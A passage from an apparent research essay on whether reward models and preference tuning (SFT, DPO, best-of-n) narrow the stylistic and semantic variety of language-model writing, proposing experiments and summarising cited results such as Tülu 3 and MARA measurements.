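The stage at which variety falls is only weak evidence about whether the reward signal causes the narrowing. SFT involves no reward, so a loss at that stage seems to have another cause. Zhang and colleagues found such a loss in the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, where the variety of meaning in poems fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. But developers may have used a reward model to choose the SFT examples, in which case its preferences would already have influenced the model during SFT. A loss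 at DPO is also ambiguous, because DPO trains the model on example texts too, and the loss may come from those texts rather than from the reward signal.

Replacing the examples separates these causes more cleanly. If many people rewrote the SFT answers in their own words, and the model then kept its stylistic variety until DPO, the original answers would be the likely cause of the early loss. For DPO, researchers could keep the same pairs of responses and reassign the preferences at random. If style narrowed just as much, the preferences would not be the cause.

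### Scoring one passage in several styles

The easiest direct test requires no training. The researcher takes a few hundred passages, has each rewritten in about eight styles with the facts unchanged, and scores every version with a reward model. The top style's average lead in reward, divided by $\beta$, predicts how much that style would dominate after training.

Bharadwaj and colleagues have done this for their five features, but none of them is a complete writing style. A stylometric version would use styles modelled on real authors, which raises two problems. A language model asked to imitate eight people may write all eight versions in something close to its own style. Rewriting can also make a passage clumsy, and a lower reward would then be justified. Having skilled people write some of the versions would help with both problems, as would asking other people to judge which versions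 are equally good.

Researchers should compare the styles' scores within each prompt as well as on average. If the same style scores highest on nearly every prompt, the reward should reduce the variation in style across prompts. If the highest-scoring style changes with the prompt, the reward may narrow the model's overall range only slightly.

### Selecting the best of n

The second test measures how selecting answers by reward affects stylistic spread. The researcher samples, say, 16 answers to each prompt from a base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The researcher then compares the stylistic variance of the selected answers across prompts with that of answers picked at random. Because the base model stays the same, neither SFT examples nor the training process can explain the difference. To study spread among repeated answers to the same prompt, the researcher would draw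 many sets of 16 for each prompt and compare the answers selected from each set.

A base model's faulty texts have to be removed first, because any reward model that works properly will score garbled output low, and this alone would lower the variance without favouring any style. Repeating the selection using length alone also helps show whether the reward model does more than pick long answers.

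Choosing from 16 samples applies fairly mild selection pressure. If two styles are equally common, one earns 0.2 more on average, and rewards within each style have a standard deviation of 1, the favoured style would be chosen only about 59% of the time. Finding little change would therefore not rule out the reward model as a cause. To predict the effect of stronger pressure, one can weight each of the same samples by $e^{r/\beta}$ and calculate the weighted variance, which estimates the spread at the theoretical optimum. At low values of $\beta$, a handful of texts will carry nearly all the weight, and the estimate becomes useless.

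### Training one model against different rewards

The most convincing test is to train copies of one model on the same prompts, for the same number of steps and with the same $\beta$, changing only the reward. The rewards could include:

- An ordinary reward model.
- The same reward model after removing some of its stylistic preferences.
- A reward model that deliberately favours an unusual style.
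- A constant reward, as a control.

If the reward causes the narrowing, the copies should move towards different styles, and the rewriting test should predict each copy's style. If they all narrow in the same way, something else is responsible. Each condition needs several runs because a single run may settle on a style partly by chance, as the runs with 1 and 2 did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues have already made a suitable pair of reward models, one of them trained with added examples in which the rejected response showed one of the unwanted features. The added examples reduced the average gap between model and human preferences from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with almost no change on a general test of reward models. The next step would be to train one language model against each reward model and compare the spread of their texts. Juzek and Ward cite an experiment on formatting features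 such as bold type and emoji, in which subtle differences in the training preferences led to large differences in the model's behaviour. This supports the claim that rewards shift style, but not necessarily that they narrow it.

Chooi proposes a version with human judges, in which identical models with the same SFT are trained on preferences from different English-speaking communities. It would cost far more, but it would answer the question about annotators that comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 can't.

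GX-Chen and colleagues measured variety before and after training on a reward model. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on real users' requests and tested it on creative questions. They also tried MARA, which modifies the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold so that they are equally probable at the optimum.

| | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
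| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA (forward KL) | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Training on the ordinary reward made the wording more varied and the meaning less varied. Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern in the Olmo Think model's stories. The small fall in distinct kinds of answer is well within the margin of error. None of the three scores isolates style, and because the experiment used only one reward model, its results can't separate the effect of that model's preferences from the effect of training.

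### Does rewarding variety bring it back?

Interventions offer another kind of evidence, because if changing only the preferences preserves variety, then preferences can at least control it. MARA kept more distinct kinds of answer than ordinary training did, but it didn't recover the lost variety of meaning. In the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often.

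Two other methods modify preference tuning to retain variety that it ordinarily loses. According to Li and colleagues, Lanchantin and others (2025) construct preference pairs that favour rare but high-quality responses, and Chung and others (2025) add a term to the DPO objective that reflects how much a response deviates from others. Li and colleagues say both methods address variety at the level of recycled words and embedding distances and don't target particular properties of a narrative. Better scores on those measures aren't enough to establish that a model writes in more voices.

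A successful intervention would also not show what caused the narrowing. For example, a bonus for rare responses could restore variety that SFT had removed. A more informative test would compare two DPO runs that start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same prompts, one with ordinary pairs and one with pairs chosen for variety. If a measure calibrated with human authors shows that the ordinary run loses stylistic variety and the other keeps it, the choice of preferred responses must account for the difference. Matching the two sets of preferred responses by author would then rule out the possibility that one set came from a wider range of writers.

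Prompting alone can restore some variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses together with their probabilities. For the Tülu model after DPO, this raised the variety of meaning in poems from 10.8% to about 30%, roughly two thirds of the base model's level. Preference tuning had evidently made the model's default answer more predictable without erasing the alternatives. This comparison measured meaning, so it doesn't show whether the alternatives differ in voice or only in subject.
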